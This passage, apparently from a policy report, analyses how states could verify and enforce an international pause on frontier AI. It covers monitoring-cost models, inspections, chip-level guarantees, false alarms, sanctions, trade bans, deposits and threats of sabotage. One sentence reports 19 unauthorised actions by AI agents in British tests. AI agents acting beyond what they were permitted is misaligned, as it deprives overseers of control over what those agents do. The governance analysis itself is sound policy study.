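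Monitoring at a rate of m findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Each country gains H − N, or 1.5, from halting together instead of racing, so neither will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than that. The maximum m is therefore 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056 findings a month. As the window shrinks, the minimum m needed to deter cheating rises towards this maximum.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff from halting, after monitoring costs |
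|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

In month 18.9, when the window is 6.89 months long, the least monitoring that would deter cheating equals the most the countries would accept. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost so much that both countries would prefer the race, which has a payoff of 1.0.

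These prices rule out near-certain detection. Even if the countries spent their whole gain from halting on monitoring at the start, they would catch only 49% of attempts within the window. Catching 90% would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains by halting. Under Gan's assumptions, countries in a voluntary agreement therefore have to accept a large chance that an attempt would succeed, and rely on nobody making one.

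### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which both states support the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both states do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
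| The states are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

With cheaper monitoring, the pause lasts until shortly before its scheduled end at 36 months, when too little time remains for a secret programme to catch up.

A mutual halt is more valuable if the follower does as much safety research as the leader. Gan's simulation suggests that this would cut the risk of catastrophe during a kept agreement by about a third. Applying that reduction to the assumed 10% risk raises H from 2.5 to 2.6. This small increase both reduces the temptation to cheat and raises what each country will pay for monitoring, so the pause can survive with a window of only 5.44 months.

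Near-equal rivals have much less time to detect cheating. A follower that is six months behind but has the leader's computing power catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible in this case, at least at the start. If the two countries are also equal in capability, any secret advance puts one of them ahead immediately, so the agreement can work only if a small lead doesn't matter. Even if a lead had to reach six months to be decisive, the agreement would fail at the standard cost of monitoring. This is a problem for the United States and China, since Amodei put the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months.

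Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the model's values for survival and control, and that the monitoring cost is illustrative. The model also treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat, although in its simulation a paused leader that is overtaken still reaches the final milestone first. The leader restarts on schedule and gets there in month 39.6, because the follower has nobody to learn from once it is ahead. The dates therefore apply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

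The risk figures matter just as much. When Gan replaces the game's assumed risks with those from the simulation, a race started at the beginning of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that risk, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would be empty and no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. The pause has support only from then until month 10.4. Oddly for a safety agreement, it requires a race to be dangerous enough that countries want to avoid it, but safe enough that the leader would join one if the follower cheated.

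Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months, far beyond 18.9. It also begins at a higher level of capability than Gan's example, which pauses when AI can automate machine learning engineering, so the date can't be carried over directly. But the window would shrink under Plan A for the same reason if computing power kept growing. Gan assumes that growth. If an order also stopped states from installing new chips, the window in this model would stay at 12 months. Even without such a ban, a shutdown order might slow the installation of chips, since companies would have less reason to buy them for a system they couldn't run.

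### What inspectors can see

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that whether states will sign an agreement can depend on whether they can verify it. For AI, inspectors have to confirm that declared data centres are doing what their owners claim and that there are no large undeclared ones.

Much of the verification at declared sites needs no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. States could start immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in. A more technical alternative is for chips to report their own location. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine methods that could be ready in about a year for checking where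 chips are, who uses them and what for. They designed these methods for export controls but think they could also help monitor international agreements. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), states can verify, now or soon, the amount of computing power and how much of it goes to training or to serving users.

Undeclared sites are harder to verify, but a large one is difficult to hide completely. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, needs more than ten megawatts of electricity, as well as cooling and network connections. Satellite images can provide independent evidence about data centres, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that facilities equivalent to about 10,000 H100s can be detected. That figure comes from a single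 analysis, which didn't establish the minimum detectable size, and the paper acknowledges that researchers have not studied active concealment enough.

Some proposals depend on finding much smaller clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would require states to keep any group of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, in a monitored facility. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Its limit on unmonitored chips is less than 1/600 of the cluster size at which, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, detection has been demonstrated. To find clusters between those two sizes, the draft would rely on supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power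 monitoring, surprise inspections, intelligence work and whistleblowers. It would also restrict research on better algorithms and check compliance partly by interviewing the researchers. Scher and colleagues think there are only thousands or tens of thousands of them.

None of these sources gives a probability to compare with the 32%. Several independent methods together would probably reach that level for a programme large enough to train a frontier model. If four such methods each had only a 10% chance of finding the programme in time, their combined chance would be 34%. Confidence should be much lower for small programmes.

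An order to switch everything off is the easiest to verify. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, notes that the technical tools for verifying workloads are not yet ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The new tools would allow the data centres to reopen for permitted work. States must therefore choose between a crude halt that is expensive but easy to check and a selective one that spares the rest of the economy but requires inspectors to know what each chip is doing.

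A first step towards the selective kind might be regular, audited reports of how companies divide their computing power between research, safety work and customers. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every restriction short of switching off the chips needs such reports, because otherwise a company could do prohibited work on chips nobody was monitoring.

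### Running models and stored weights

Training a frontier model is comparatively easy to observe because it occupies thousands of chips and takes time. Running a finished model, called inference, uses the same kinds of chips in the same buildings as permitted work. Scher and colleagues' agreement would allow inference on existing systems, so its inspectors mainly have to distinguish inference from training. A shutdown order aimed at one system is harder to verify because inspectors must find out which model is running.

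Researchers are working on this for known data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) aims to confirm that outputs came from the computations their owners claim, and that owners have accounted for everything the data centre did. One general approach is to record what enters and leaves a cluster and repeat a random sample of the work. If the declared model turns the recorded input into the recorded output, the declaration was accurate for that sample. Random checks suit deterrence because the operator doesn't know in advance which computations the inspectors will repeat.

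Inference also weakens any limit that covers only training. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) observes that a model can gain new capabilities without a new training run if it is given more computing power to reason with. Better algorithms weaken such a limit too, because they let a developer do more while staying under it.

Stored weights are even harder to detect, because a copy that nobody is running uses no noticeable power and needs no special building. Inspectors can watch a government destroy the copies it has declared, but they cannot establish that there are no others.

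Destroying the declared copies could also use up too much of honest states' response window. In Gan's example, the initial catch-up time is 12 months and the states need a window of at least 6.89, which leaves 5.1 months for restarting. If honest states deleted their weights and needed six months to retrain the model, the agreement would lack support from the first day. Honest states would be better able to respond if the weights were instead locked in a way that let all the members recover them together.

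### Guarantees built into the chips

Inspectors would have less to do if chips could report on their own use. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small "guarantee processor" that sits beside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It produces verifiable statements about what the chip has done and can enforce rules about what it may do next. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work.

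Rivals would have to trust the processor, and each would suspect the other of building in a secret weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest three remedies. States could jointly review an existing design, preferably an open-source one. They could design a new one together and justify each choice to one another. Or two blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock itself if their outputs differed, so neither bloc would have to trust the other's processor. Duplication might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip, which Aarne and Petrie think is tolerable.

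Monitors would also test a random sample of finished chips. If they tested one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch with 1,000 compromised chips, well above the 32% needed for deterrence in the standard example. The chance would fall to 32% for a batch with about 380 compromised chips, and to 10% for one with 100. Sampling therefore works well against large violations but poorly against the theft of a model, for which Aarne and Petrie say a single compromised device might be enough.

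Their scheme also doesn't cover existing chips, which lack the processor, so states would have to register and monitor those separately. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) describes a different design that works with existing hardware. A related post, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, argues that monitoring doesn't have to make every violation impossible, because members of an agreement want to avoid discovery. Deterrence depends on how likely detection is and how severe the consequences of discovery are, which is the same logic as the 32% condition.

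*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a November paper from the Safe AI Forum, groups the two countries' options into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. It treats the three as complementary and cautions that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Interest in technical proof extends beyond the West. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), written from Tsinghua University in Beijing, opens the case for it with 19 unauthorised actions by American companies' AI agents in British tests. Official talks are some way behind, since the incident-notification system described in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) cannot show that a government with nothing to report is complying.

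### When inspection itself is dangerous

Gan attributes the limit on monitoring to the resources it uses. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think inspections usually cost a trivial amount compared with an arms race. In their theory, monitoring is limited because inspectors learn too much. An inspection that confirms a base has no banned weapons may also reveal how to attack it.

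Monitoring therefore has to be transparent enough that the inspected state would expect to be caught if it cheated, and secure enough that the inspecting state isn't tempted to exploit what it learns. Suppose inspections that detect cheating with probability q also give the inspecting state information worth 3q if it breaks the halt. It would then get N + 3q by breaking the halt, which is no more than H as long as q is at most 50%. Any q between 32% and 50% meets both requirements. If the information is worth 5q, the upper limit falls to 30% and no level of inspection works, even though both states would still prefer a mutual halt to a race.

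Coe and Vaynman find that without this conflict, a deal is always possible however strong the temptation to cheat, because the states can add inspections until cheating is no longer worthwhile. They use the conflict to explain three historical failures. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them. The most successful agreement of that period covered large warships, which spies could count from outside. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor without entering the other's territory, and agreed to inspections only in the rare cases where they thought these would reveal little else.

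AI has features of both the easy and the hard cases. Daley compares it with missile silos, which are large, fixed and distinctive, and with biotechnology, where the same vessel can produce beer, vaccines or weapons. From outside, a data centre is as visible as a silo, but the same chips inside it may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. An inspector checking a training limit could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and how a leading laboratory organises its work. The monitoring state may also store the data and analyse it later with better AI, so the inspected state must consider what its rival might infer in future.

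A full shutdown would ease this conflict in one way, because inspectors would learn fewer secrets from an idle data centre than from a busy one. But it would also need closer monitoring. Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban on all nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden weapons matter more when nobody else has any. Similarly, a secret AI system would be worth most if all the others were off.

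The most direct reply is to use technology that separates evidence of compliance from everything else. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which confidential data never leaves the monitored building, even encrypted, and inspectors receive only information both sides agreed on in advance. Daley calls this property "filterability" and wants the inspected state to be able to check what the monitors collected and kept. Daley considers it still conjecture whether filterability would withstand a hostile government, and no filter can stop intelligence agencies from combining the results with other sources.

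Others would accept a less certain agreement. An essay from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences on arms control with Russia argues that the risk of a partner cheating is acceptable if the partner would not otherwise limit its forces at all. An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that states have reached arms agreements in both tense and calm periods, and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations. The case for accepting the risk of cheating is stronger when one violation does limited damage than when one hidden system could give its owner a decisive lead.

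### False alarms

Gan assumes that every finding is true, and Coe and Vaynman's monitors can miss a violation but never report one that didn't happen. Real monitors would make both mistakes. Suppose a state thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is cheating, and its monitors detect half of all cheaters but also raise the alarm about 10% of honest states. In 1,000 such situations, they would raise the alarm about 25 of the 50 cheaters and 95 of the 950 honest states. After an alarm, the chance that the rival was cheating would therefore be only 21%.

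The state then has to decide whether to resume. If the rival is cheating, resuming raises the state's payoff from 0.6 to 1.0. If the rival is honest, resuming ends a working halt and lowers the state's payoff from 2.5 to 1.0. Resuming therefore makes sense only if the state is at least 79% sure that the rival is cheating. A sensible government would ignore the alarm, and a rival that could predict this would not be deterred by it.

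A second, more careful check can solve this. Suppose inspectors visit the site after each alarm, recognise 90% of real violations and wrongly accuse only 2% of honest states. If they confirm the alarm, the chance that the state is cheating rises to 92%, which is enough to justify a response. The two checks together catch 45% of cheaters, more than the 32% required. But the visit leaves less time to respond, and it gives the inspected state the strongest reason to worry about its secrets.

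If governments do act on false alarms, complying is worth less. A 10% chance that a mistaken accusation will end the halt lowers the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.35 and raises the chance of detection needed for deterrence from 32% to 39%. More sensitive monitors can therefore weaken an agreement if most of the additional alarms they raise are false.

Governments faced this problem in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides needed inspections to settle doubtful cases. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley stresses that these numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept and how much espionage it feared, rather than science. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground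 tests.

Daley expects the same argument over AI, with opponents of an agreement treating every conceivable violation as proof that nobody can verify it. Rivals can guard against this by testing monitoring methods together before they negotiate. An international group of scientists spent two decades doing this for nuclear tests, and negotiators later built its work into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

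## Sanctions, payments and the threat of force

The threat of sanctions deters a state from cheating on the shutdown only if the states that would have to impose them are willing to do so when they catch it cheating.

With the payoffs used so far (D = 3.2, H = 2.5, N = 1.0, E = 0.6), a sanction that is certain to follow must lower the defector's payoff by more than 0.7 to deter defection. If there is only a 32% chance that it will follow, it must lower the payoff by about 2.2, from 3.2 to 1.0, which is what the defector would get in an open race.

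### What punishing costs the punisher

Sanctions also hurt the state that imposes them, through lost exports, more expensive imports and retaliation. Suppose a state that has halted finds its rival running the system. Its payoff is 0.6 if it does nothing and 1.0 if it resumes. It can also impose a sanction that lowers its own payoff by 0.3 but may persuade the rival to halt again, which would restore the payoff of 2.5. The sanction is better than resuming only if its chance of success is at least 0.7 ÷ 1.9, or 37%. A harsher sanction that lowers the state's payoff by 0.6 needs a 53% chance. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, notes that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe.

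Even a state determined to punish a defector may be persuaded to stop, because both sides gain if the defector halts again in return for relief. But a defector that ran for a quarter of the period and halted for the rest would get about 2.68, more than the 2.5 from complying throughout. If it expects to be forgiven on those terms, it will cheat. To prevent this, the settlement would have to make the defector repay at least 0.18, and the punisher would have to hold out for that repayment while losing money every day. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) names the difficulty of finding punishments that survive renegotiation as one obstacle to cooperation in large groups.

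A threat to punish is much more believable if the punisher gains by carrying it out. Barrett's example is the dispute over the steel tariffs that the United States imposed in 2002. The World Trade Organization ruled against them, and its rules then allowed the European Union to respond with its own tariffs. The EU planned to target politically sensitive goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a contested state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

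The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, relied on violators to carry out their own penalty. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country had to agree to its own limit for that period, so it could cancel out the penalty by insisting on a generous limit, or it could miss the target again. A shutdown order would repeat this mistake if it required a violator to keep its system off for an extra six months, since only the violator could carry out that penalty.

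### A trade ban that nobody has to use

In "The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements" (1997), Scott Barrett showed that a credible threat to ban trade with outsiders, combined with a minimum participation clause, can sustain full cooperation without any state losing trade. The ten-state dilemma from earlier shows how. Each halt is worth 1 to every state, and the halting state gives up 3.5, so halting leaves it 2.5 worse off whatever the others do. Suppose that each state also gains 1 from trading with each of the other nine, and that members of the agreement do not trade with outsiders.

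An outsider always gets 9 in this example, because each new member adds 1 to its safety and takes away 1 of its trade. A state that joins five others gets 7.5 and would do better outside. If it joins six others it gets 9.5, and if it joins all nine it gets 15.5. Beyond this tipping point every remaining state wants to join, while below it members want to leave. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, give the general formula for a ban that cuts trade in both directions. A state joins if the number of other members is at least

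(n − 1) ÷ 2 + f ÷ 2t,

where n is the number of states, f is what a state saves by free riding and t is the value of trade with one partner. Here that is 4.5 + 1.25, or 5.75.

The participation clause gets the states past the tipping point. If neither the halt nor the ban takes effect until seven states have joined, a state risks nothing by signing early. Without the clause, no state wants to join first, because a lone member would bear the burden of its halt and lose all its trade.

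The threat also has to be credible. When nine states have joined and one holds out, the ban costs each member 1 in lost trade, so they would rather not impose it. That changes if open trade causes enough leakage, meaning customers and investment lost to the holdout. If leakage would cost each member 1.2, each is 0.2 better off with the ban, so they will impose it. Barrett thinks leakage made the trade ban in the ozone treaty credible.

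Countries that differ may not fit this pattern. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) models two groups of countries with different demand for fuel and different exposure to climate damage. Depending on the parameter values, the threat of an embargo can be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive. In some cases an embargo would hold the agreement together, but the members would not want to impose it. Payments between members can sometimes solve this. In the ten-state example, suppose one member trades so heavily with the holdout that the ban would leave it worse off by 1 overall, while the other eight would still gain 0.2 each. Their combined gain of 1.6 is enough to compensate the ninth and keep the threat credible.

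### Climate clubs and the problem of retaliation

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, proposed using tariffs instead of a ban. Members of his climate club agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model of 15 regions and found that no region joined without a tariff.

In his worked example, the carbon price is $25 a ton, the tariff is 4%, and every other rich country has joined. The United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside the club if there were no tariff, but $44.1 billion a year better off inside with it. Only $15.6 billion of this $52.3 billion difference comes from avoiding the members' tariffs. The other $36.7 billion comes from the tariffs that the United States could charge the remaining outsiders.

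The club also fails if it asks for too much. Almost every region accepts a carbon price of $50 with a tariff of 5%, but at $100 most prefer to pay the tariff. At medium tariff rates, the world ends up with a lower carbon price under the $100 target than under the $50 one. A shutdown order requires a state to give up an entire activity, so it resembles the high target more than the low one. A modest tariff might get states to accept a limit on training but be far too weak to make them switch off systems they depend on.

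Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg object that a promise not to retaliate isn't credible, because an outsider facing tariffs does better by retaliating. *Boon or Bane?*, a study of retaliation, finds that most earlier work in favour of tariffs made the same assumption as Nordhaus. Once outsiders can retaliate, the tipping point always lies above half of the other states. A government that gives each of the others an even chance of joining will therefore stay out, even if every state would be better off with all of them in. If free riding is worth more than trade with everyone else combined, linking the agreement to trade does not help.

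Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with students at two German universities, in groups of five. Each student repeatedly handed in either a red card, which helped the whole group, or a black card, which was better for the student alone. In the "low" version, each student earned 14 tokens if all five played red and 9 if all played black, while a lone black card earned 17. The students could vote to switch to a linked game that represented mutual trade penalties, though the instructions never used the words "trade" or "public good". In the linked game, a lone black card earned 13 instead of 17, but a lone red card earned 2 instead of 6. In the "high" version, trade was worth three times as much, and red was the better choice in the linked game if three others played it, instead of all four.

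The groups first played five rounds without the link, then played four more sets of five rounds, voting on the link before each set. Under the unilateral rule, a single vote imposed the link on everyone and nobody had to play red. Under the multilateral rule, the link needed three votes out of five in the high version and four in the low one, and everyone who had voted for it had to play red. Each row of the table covers 20 groups.

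| Version | Groups that linked at the first vote | Red cards in those groups | Groups that linked at the last vote | Red cards in those groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral, high | 80% | 85% | 80% | 94% |
| Multilateral, high | 50% | 98% | 95% | 99% |
| Unilateral, low | 100% | 58% | 75% | 72% |
| Multilateral, low | 40% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

Students tried the link sooner when one of them could impose it, but the link failed more often. In the unilateral low version, the groups earned 10.8 tokens a round after the first vote, less than the 11.3 they had earned with no link. Under the unilateral rule, groups rarely recovered from a failure; in 15 of 18 cases they failed again or gave up the link. The published version of the study, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022), concludes that success required both a majority and a commitment by that majority.

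The experiment assumed free trade whenever the games were not linked, so it cannot show how much damage a real trade war would do. But it suggests that one government threatening tariffs to enforce an AI halt would do worse than a group that had agreed on a threshold and committed to act once it was reached.

Linking the two issues can have other side effects. Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, finds that if a government values trade and the environment independently, the link strengthens cooperation on one at the expense of the other. *Trade sanctions in international environmental policy* describes models in which sanctions impede cooperation because they reduce a country's losses from acting alone. In an AI halt, a state whose tariffs protected it from leakage would lose less by staying halted when others did not, so its threat to resume would be less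 convincing.

### Is enforcement the right remedy?

Some scholars doubt that treaties need much punishment to work. In "On Compliance" (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally mean to keep their agreements, and that when they fail, it is usually because the wording is ambiguous, their capacity is limited or change takes time. They recommended reporting, technical help and patient discussion instead of sanctions, because sanctions are costly and governments rarely use them.

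Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with treaties and that enforcement has had little to do with it, but they reject the conclusion that enforcement is unnecessary. States often comply because they have written treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. The further an agreement takes states from what they would otherwise do, the more they gain by cheating and the more enforcement it needs. Barrett's example is the UN's framework convention on climate change, which nearly every country had joined by 2008. Compliance was perfect, but the convention did not require any country to cut emissions.

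An order to stop training frontier models would have an excellent compliance record, since most states have never trained one, but that record would be little evidence of how the two or three that have would behave. For those states, halting means giving up something valuable, which is the situation Downs and colleagues have in mind. The managerial view better fits governments that defect through inattention, because they lack inspectors and a sanction cannot supply them.

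Strong enforcement can also make an agreement harder to reach, as the political scientist James Fearon argued in "Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation" (1998). States bargain over the terms before they enforce them, and the longer a deal will last, the more they can gain by holding out for better terms. Suppose two states are choosing between two versions of a halt. One gives the first state 2.7 a year and the second 2.3, and the other reverses the shares. Until they agree, each gets 1.0 a year. If the halt will last only one year, the better version is worth an extra 0.4 to a state, but a year's delay loses it at least 1.3, so each does better to settle quickly. If enforcement is strong enough to make the halt last ten years, the better version is worth an extra 4, and a state could hold out for three years to get it. If the AI system is dangerous, three years of argument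 might be worse than a weakly enforced agreement signed at once.

States that expect strict enforcement may also refuse to join, especially if they might be punished by mistake. Suppose monitors lead to sanctions against 50% of cheaters and 10% of honest members. Cheating raises the chance of a sanction by 40 percentage points, so the sanction must be at least 1.75 to outweigh the 0.7 gained by cheating. Honest members would then lose a tenth of the sanction on average. A state that gains 1.5 from the halt will accept that loss, but one that gains only 0.2 will stay out if the sanction is larger than 2. To keep both states in and deter cheating, negotiators have to set the sanction between 1.75 and 2, unless they improve the monitoring. If the monitors wrongly accused 2% of honest members instead of 10%, the range would run from about 1.5 to 10.

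Fear of penalties can also lead negotiators to ask for very little, which Barrett sees as the weakness of treaties that everyone joins. He adds that the same penalty must apply to non-members, or a state could escape it by leaving.

### The draft treaty against superintelligence

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) covers members, outsiders and states that leave, starting from a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years before someone else did. They think the two countries could bring in nearly all other states, using economic sanctions where inducements were not enough, but accept that the political will for such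 an agreement does not yet exist.

In a separate essay on states that refuse to join, the MIRI Technical Governance Team sets out the coalition's incentives and penalties. Members would get access to its supervised computing clusters, and poorer members would also get technical help and pay a smaller share of the monitoring costs. Outsiders could not buy advanced chips or the machines that make them, and could not sell AI services to members. It would be an offence for citizens of member states to fund, teach or carry out banned research anywhere in the world. If a state moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware. A member that withdrew would have to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its chip clusters, and would still face these measures afterwards if it pursued superintelligence.

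Some of these threats are more credible than others. Members' own AI companies would welcome a ban on foreign AI services because it protects them from competitors who ignore the rules, which makes the ban credible for the same reason as Barrett's trade ban. Refusing to sell chips costs the seller money, but it limits what the outsider can do as well as punishing it. That matters because a punished state may continue anyway. The MIRI team cites North Korea, which met crippling sanctions after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as a model of how the world handles such cases, but North Korea still built its weapons. If one unauthorised superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, as the team believes, a penalty that the offender can endure isn't enough.

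The supply chain gives the coalition power over outsiders, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the leading AI processors. That power is much weaker against the founders. If China or the United States defected, only the other would be strong enough to punish it, so the problem would again be the two-state game. The essay concedes that members with their own computing hardware might abandon the agreement and join the race if they were not sure of stopping a breakout.

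Legitimacy is another difficulty. Barrett asks who is entitled to decide what a country should do and how severely to punish it, and thinks harsh trade measures in support of an unfair agreement might only provoke a trade war. A state that never signed a shutdown order could reasonably ask the same about one written in Washington and Beijing.

### Throttling as a bargaining chip

Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, start from the problem that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling", or holding China back, to get a deal that slows both countries. The United States would give up this threat in exchange for both countries slowing down, a trade summarized in their subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing".

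This differs from punishing a defector because it makes having no agreement worse. If a halt that froze the present gap were worth 0.9 to China and racing were worth 1.0, China would refuse. If throttling reduced the value of racing to 0.5, China would accept the same terms. But it would have signed to escape the throttling, and once that ended it would have a grievance and the means to defect. The threat can therefore get China to sign without getting it to comply, unless the restrictions return automatically after a violation. Better terms would make the halt itself worth more to China, which would make it more likely both to sign and to comply.

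The threat is also credible only if the United States would accept the harm to itself from carrying it out, and recent experience is discouraging. During 2025 the United States and China escalated their trade and technology restrictions, then negotiated to roll them back. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that Washington then held back from new export controls or sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage for fear of upsetting the truce. The move to tighten chip restrictions in November 2026 shows that this reluctance was not permanent. Even so, a Chinese official could reasonably expect Washington to negotiate over a threat to throttle as soon as China retaliated.

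Beijing would also have to believe that the throttling would stop once it agreed. Otherwise the throttling would make China more afraid of halting first, as the existing chip controls do.

### Paying states to halt

A payment can change a state's incentives as much as a sanction without antagonizing it. If halting earned a state an extra 0.8, H would rise from 2.5 to 3.3, just above D. However, it is difficult to find someone to fund the payment. If two equal states each paid the other 0.8 for halting, the payments would cancel out and both would stay at 2.5, though a state that defected would lose the payment it received.

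The same money works better as a deposit. Suppose each state places 1.0 with a neutral party and forfeits it to the other if it runs the system while the other halts. A lone defector's payoff falls from 3.2 to 2.2, and the betrayed state's rises from 0.6 to 1.6. If both run the system, each gets its deposit back and its payoff is still 1.0. Halting is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so the deposit removes both fear and greed as reasons to run the system. No government has to decide to impose the penalty, because the neutral party already holds the money.

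Like any other sanction, the deposit has to be larger if detection is uncertain. Its holder has to be beyond the reach of both governments and able to rule on whether a violation took place. Money is also a poor substitute for some losses, so a government that fears military defeat will not feel compensated by its rival's deposit.

Payments are most promising when a few states bear unusually high costs. In the weakest-link example, where safety is worth 10 to each of ten states and all must halt, suppose halting costs one state 12 instead of 3.5, because its economy depends on serving the system to foreign customers. It would lose 2 by joining. The other nine would gain 6.5 each, so they could cover that loss by paying about 0.22 each. But since the shutdown fails without the tenth state, it could demand far more than 2, up to the 58.5 that the others gain in total. Every other state would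 also have a reason to exaggerate its costs.

Badly designed payments can increase the activity they are meant to end. Under the Kyoto Protocol, companies in developing countries could earn credits for destroying HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making refrigerants. Barrett cites an estimate that they could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerants, which gave them a reason to produce more. Ending these emissions directly would have cost less than €100 million and saved €4.6 billion in credits. If a shutdown fund paid for each data centre that closed, states could build data centres just to be paid for closing them. Negotiators could prevent this by basing payments on capacity at a date before the talks began.

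### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals may restrain each other without any treaty. A state that saw another making a bid for AI dominance could sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks on a training run and going as far as strikes on data centres. If every state expects this, none has a reason to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the major powers' position.

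Successful sabotage stops the system, which most sanctions can't do. Suppose a halted state discovers a breakout and has a 50% chance of disabling it. Its payoff returns to 2.5 if it succeeds and is 0.6 if it fails, so it expects 1.55 before subtracting the cost of the sabotage. Resuming its own programme is worth 1.0, so sabotage is better if it costs less than 0.55. But if the attack could start a war that would lower the state's payoff by 20, a 3% chance of war is enough to make sabotage worse than resuming, and the other side can work this out too. The threat is therefore much more believable against a small state than against a nuclear power, although the nuclear powers lead in AI.

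Critics have focused on how much a would-be saboteur can observe. Jason Ross Arnold, in "Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem" (2025), argues that governments may overlook a dangerous project or mistake a harmless one for a threat, since data centres and chips reveal only part of the progress. In the previous section's false-alarm example, an alarm was right only 21% of the time, so a government that attacked on such evidence would usually be attacking a state that had kept its word. According to "Refining MAIM" (2025) by David Abecassis, one of the draft treaty's authors, a threat of sabotage needs a red line that both sides understand and that a rival can see being crossed while there is still time to act.

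Sabotage also works better against training than against a finished system. An attack on a data centre can interrupt a training run that needs thousands of chips for months, but it can't destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere. A state that fears attack has good reason to make such copies, disperse its chips and build underground, all of which would make a later shutdown order harder to verify. Plan A's "mutually assured compute destruction", which leaves each country's newest computers within the other's reach, would make a strike more likely to succeed. But a country would have to agree to be vulnerable, and its rival would still have to find any computers it had kept back.

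## Evidence from the Montreal Protocol

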